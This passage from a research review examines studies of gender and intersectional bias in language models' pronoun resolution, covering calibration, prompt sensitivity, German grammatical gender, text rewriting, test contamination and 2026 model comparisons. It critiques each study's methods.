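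*The Confidence Trap*, from January 2026, applies this measure to six open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took each model's probabilities for the male and female pronouns where the pronoun occurs, without asking the model whom the pronoun referred to. They counted the model's preferred pronoun as correct if it matched the one human annotators had labelled as the stereotype. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with a stereotype, so a low calibration error doesn't mean that a model is fair.

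The study calculates errors by gender in two ways. One groups the sentences by the model's preferred pronoun, and the other groups them by the human label. These are the WinoBias results, in percentage points:

| Model | Model prefers "he" | Model prefers "she" | Labelled male | Labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 15.0 | 17.9 | 20.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 24.9 | 19.7 | 55.9 |
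| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8 | 15.6 | 6.7 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 59.6 |
| Falcon3 7B | 16.0 | 13.8 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 25.5 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 60.6 |

For four of the six models, the gender with the larger error depends on whether sentences are grouped by the model's answer or by the label. Gemma's figures are the most extreme, but a hypothetical model that prefers "he" with 95% confidence in every sentence would produce very similar figures. If half the labels are male, that model's accuracy is 50%, so its error is 45 points when sentences are grouped by its answers. When they are grouped by label, its error is 5 points on male sentences, which it always gets right, and 95 points on female sentences, which it always gets wrong.

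The paper concludes from the grouping by label that most of the models are less reliable for female pronouns. But the large errors in the last column could also mean that the models tend to choose "he". When the researchers grouped by the model's answer, there was no consistent pattern across the datasets. "She" had the larger error for two of the six models on WinoBias, three on GenderLex and five on Winogender.

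The researchers also tried a standard correction that adjusts a model's probabilities using labelled examples. It made the model's confidence more accurate, reducing the calibration error on WinoBias to about a third. But it also made Qwen's answers more stereotyped, raising their agreement with the human labels from 61.1% to 76.4%. The researchers warn that such a correction doesn't remove bias.

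A model's confidence is easier to interpret when the pronoun has a correct antecedent. In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) built a coreference dataset of 31,756 examples about gender and occupation and tested eight open models. One Mistral model was very confident in its wrong answers, which made it less fair by their measure. Equalized odds, a common fairness measure that compares error rates between groups, did not detect this because it doesn't account for how confident a model is in its mistakes.

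### Race, age and other attributes

A system could treat women and men equally overall while doing worse on, say, older women. *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (2025) introduces WinoIdentity, which adds words for race, age and other characteristics to tests like WinoBias. It measures how a model's confidence in the right antecedent varies between groups.

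The paper tests five models and reports confidence differences of more than 20% for seven of ten attributes. The differences were larger for people with two disadvantages. This is some of the most direct evidence that coreference bias isn't limited to gender.

The models also did poorly when the added word described a dominant group. Writers rarely mention that someone is white, as the Flickr captions showed, so a phrase like "the white lawyer" is unusual and may suggest that race matters to the story. Some of the difficulty could therefore come from the unusual wording rather than bias against the group. The differences between groups are better evidence of bias than the low overall performance, although they could also partly reflect how common each description is in ordinary text.

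### How much the prompt matters

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They gave six open models descriptions of people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured which pronoun the models preferred. The prompts varied in whether they included an instruction and whether they mentioned gender. For example, one version asked for the first word that comes to mind, and another for the first "gendered pronoun".

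They measured the difference between two prompts as

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g)-P_2(g)\right|$$

where $g$ is "he", "she" or "they". If the probabilities change from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the difference is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the two prompts produce entirely different pronouns.

The average for most models was about 0.5. Gao and Kreiss take this to mean that the pronoun changed in roughly half of the cases, but the same average could come from a moderate shift in every case. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Both made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The effect was larger when the researchers counted the models' choices than when they used probabilities.

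One would expect some of these changes from a cooperative reader, since asking for a pronoun is a different request from asking for any word. In the paper's printed examples of the multiple-choice prompts, the last option is "She" in the version that doesn't mention gender and "They" in the version that does. If the researchers used these options exactly as printed, that difference alone would make "they" more common.

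They also repeated two earlier bias tests with small changes to the wording. In one, they put "Gender Bias Test:" before each question. The table shows the bias scores of four versions of the model Flan-T5 on the two sets of questions reported:

| Model | Set 1, original | Set 1, changed | Set 2, original | Set 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
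| XL | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The paper states that measured bias can reverse, but in this table only the Large model's does, and its new scores are fairly close to zero. The falls are dramatic in every row. Yet the models' answers also became much less varied, so some models may simply have given the same answer more often, whatever the question. That would lower the bias score without making the model any less stereotyped. (In the other repeated test, the text gives Vicuna 13B's sensitivity as 0.396 and the table gives 0.596. The table is probably right, because the text also describes a change of nearly 60%.)

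Gao and Kreiss call this behaviour "testing mode" but don't suggest that the models know they are being tested. A simpler explanation is that models have learned to respond differently to bias tests, which look different from other text.

Context can change a model's answers even when the test sentence stays the same. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) replaced the pronouns in the WinoPron sentences with blanks for the model to fill with a male or female pronoun. In one sentence, a mechanic tells a customer that "BLANK had completed the repair". They then added a sentence before it in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car would be ready, which indicates the customer's gender but gives no information about the mechanic's.

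Given the sentences alone, four of the five open models tended to choose pronouns that matched people's gender stereotypes about the roles. With the extra sentence, the correlation with stereotypes weakened and mostly disappeared, and the models instead tended to repeat the customer's pronoun. When the customer was male, only Llama 3.1 8B still had a significant correlation, and it was weaker than before.

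The extra sentence therefore replaced one irrelevant influence with another. A developer who saw only the second result could conclude that the model had no stereotypes about mechanics, when a nearby pronoun had overridden them. Kumar and colleagues also found that the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns affected the answers. They didn't compare the results with human answers, so it isn't clear how much an irrelevant pronoun would influence people doing the same task.

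Two tests can also give different results for the same model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers 16 reward models, which developers use to score answers when they train other models. On Winogender, six of them lean male, four lean female and six have no clear preference. Adding an explicit instruction to the Winogender prompt changed 9% to 32% of the individual decisions. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped text, 12 of the 16 prefer the gender stereotype, including three of the six with no clear preference on Winogender. Both tests could be right, because an overall preference for one gender is different from a stereotype about jobs.

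### Pronouns in German

Unlike English, German normally marks a person's gender on both the article and the noun, so *der Tierarzt* is a male vet and *die Tierärztin* is a female vet. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) uses this marking to test whether grammar keeps models from relying on stereotypes.

In their task, the first sentence introduces someone with a pronoun, such as a female vet who needs coffee because "she" got up early. The last sentence mentions the vet again, and the model has to choose the same pronoun. Up to five sentences about another person with a different pronoun can come in between. The researchers tested seven models that support German, with up to 70 billion parameters. The options were *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she"), and two newer gender-neutral pronouns, *xier* and *en*.

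With no introduction at all, the models were almost perfect on *er* and *sie*, because the noun gives the answer. They almost never chose a gender-neutral pronoun, even after a gender-neutral noun. An introduction that used the pronoun helped a great deal, but sentences about another person made all the pronouns harder. Average accuracy across all the versions with an introduction was:

| Pronoun | Accuracy |
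|---|---|
| *er* | 66.5% |
| *sie* | 63.2% |
| *xier* | 66.7% |
| *en* | 23.5% |

The difference between *er* and *sie* was not statistically significant. Most mistakes repeated the other person's pronoun, much as the models in Kumar and colleagues' study did in English. Three people checked 600 of the examples and got all of them right.

Stereotypes had little consistent influence. Some mistakes fit them, such as the tendency to use *sie* for cashiers, but the models also tended to use *sie* for stockbrokers and the masculine form for hairdressers. A model's pattern for one grammatical form of a pronoun didn't significantly predict its pattern for another.

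Mewes and colleagues conclude that gender marking reduces bias. This is plausible for their task, where the noun repeats the information that the model needs. But a model can have a stereotype about vets that the task doesn't reveal, because the grammar already determines the answer. The comparison with English also relies on earlier work with a different dataset, and GRUFF doesn't include chat or reasoning models. Mewes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models did barely better than chance on the English task when sentences about other people came in between.

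### Rewriting longer texts

People often ask language models to rewrite or summarise a text, and the model then has to produce pronouns for people it didn't introduce. *ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) contains 640 short messages and notes for testing this, averaging 66 words each. A hundred people in Ireland, India and the United States wrote them. Each text refers to its main person by a name, an occupation, a title like "Mrs." or a family term like "husband", and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person.

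The researchers distinguish misgendering, which means changing a person's stated gender, from gendering, which means adding a gender that the text didn't give. In April 2025, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and as humour. Another model identified the pronouns in the rewritten texts, and the researchers checked them by hand.

When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender. They followed stereotypes, using "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. If the person's description had no strong association with either gender, the models used "he" more often than "she".

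In one example, the original text refers to a Mrs. Thompson as "they". GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" in a quotation. Titles and family terms had the highest rates of such changes. But "Mrs." indicates a woman, so a model that writes "she" is using information in the text and not only a stereotype. The gender added for nurses and doctors is clearer evidence of stereotyping, because those words don't indicate gender.

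The models' output also reflected assumptions about couples. In a text where Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", the phrase became "her husband", which made Eli a woman. The models occasionally replaced a stated "he" with neutral wording, for example for a florist and a hairdresser. The researchers saw this only when the stated gender went against the stereotype or the occupation was neutral. Someone who reads only the output can mistake such a change for inclusive language, but it removes the information that the florist is a man.

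ProText is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice question about two occupations, but it covers only two models, both now old, and two requests. The models' low error rates for stated pronouns suggest that a model can do well on short pronoun tests and still add stereotyped genders when it writes freely.

### Test sentences in the training data

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* also warns that language models may have seen WinoBias in training. Kotek and colleagues' 2023 study describes a blog post by Kapoor and Narayanan, who considered this very likely for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested both models on WinoBias anyway:

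| Model | Wrong on pro-stereotypical | Wrong on anti-stereotypical | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 34% | 22 points | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 26% | 18 points | 3.2 |

GPT-4 is less biased when bias is measured as the difference between error rates on anti-stereotypical and pro-stereotypical sentences, but more biased when it is measured as their ratio, because GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes overall. There is a gap by either measure, so if GPT-4 saw WinoBias in training, it still did not learn to answer both kinds of sentence equally well. Such leakage would make good results harder to trust, but it does not explain the gap.

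WinoBias contains each sentence with both pronouns, so seeing the sentences in training would not by itself lead a model to prefer one pronoun. It would narrow the stereotype gap only if the model also learned the answers.

The WinoIdentity paper argues that models' poor results on its altered sentences show that they rely more on memorisation than on reasoning. This is possible, but the added descriptions could make the sentences harder even for a model that had never seen the originals. A more direct test would compare models' results on WinoBias with their results on new sentences of the same kind and difficulty. Kotek and colleagues' new sentences can't be used for this because they have no correct answers. The researchers published only one of the four versions of each sentence to keep the set useful for longer.

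Keeping test sentences private wouldn't solve the problem that Gao and Kreiss raise. If models respond to the general style of a bias test, a new test in the same style could produce the same unusual behaviour.

### Models from 2026

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the models short phrases in the style of a young child and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. One phrase is about a favourite doll, and its counterpart is about a Superman figure. This task also requires a model to infer gender from a stereotype, although it isn't pronoun resolution.

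The table shows how far the answers of six of the models departed from the stereotype. A value of 0% means the model always guessed the stereotyped gender, and 100% means it always guessed the other one. A non-binary writer counts as halfway.

| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% |
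| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Bolzoni and Capraro were mainly interested in the difference between the two columns. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4-Flash departed from the stereotype significantly more often for feminine phrases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral did so for masculine ones. The result for Sonnet was no longer significant without the three pairs of phrases that state the writer's gender. The difference was not significant for the other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

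A model can show no difference between the columns and still follow stereotypes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 followed the stereotype almost 90% of the time for both kinds of phrase, even though most of the phrases don't mention the writer's gender. However, the prompt required them to choose a gender, and the phrases gave them little else to go on. As with the doctor and the nurse, there was no correct answer, so the results show which assumptions the models make but not whether they would keep to them when a text contradicts the stereotype.
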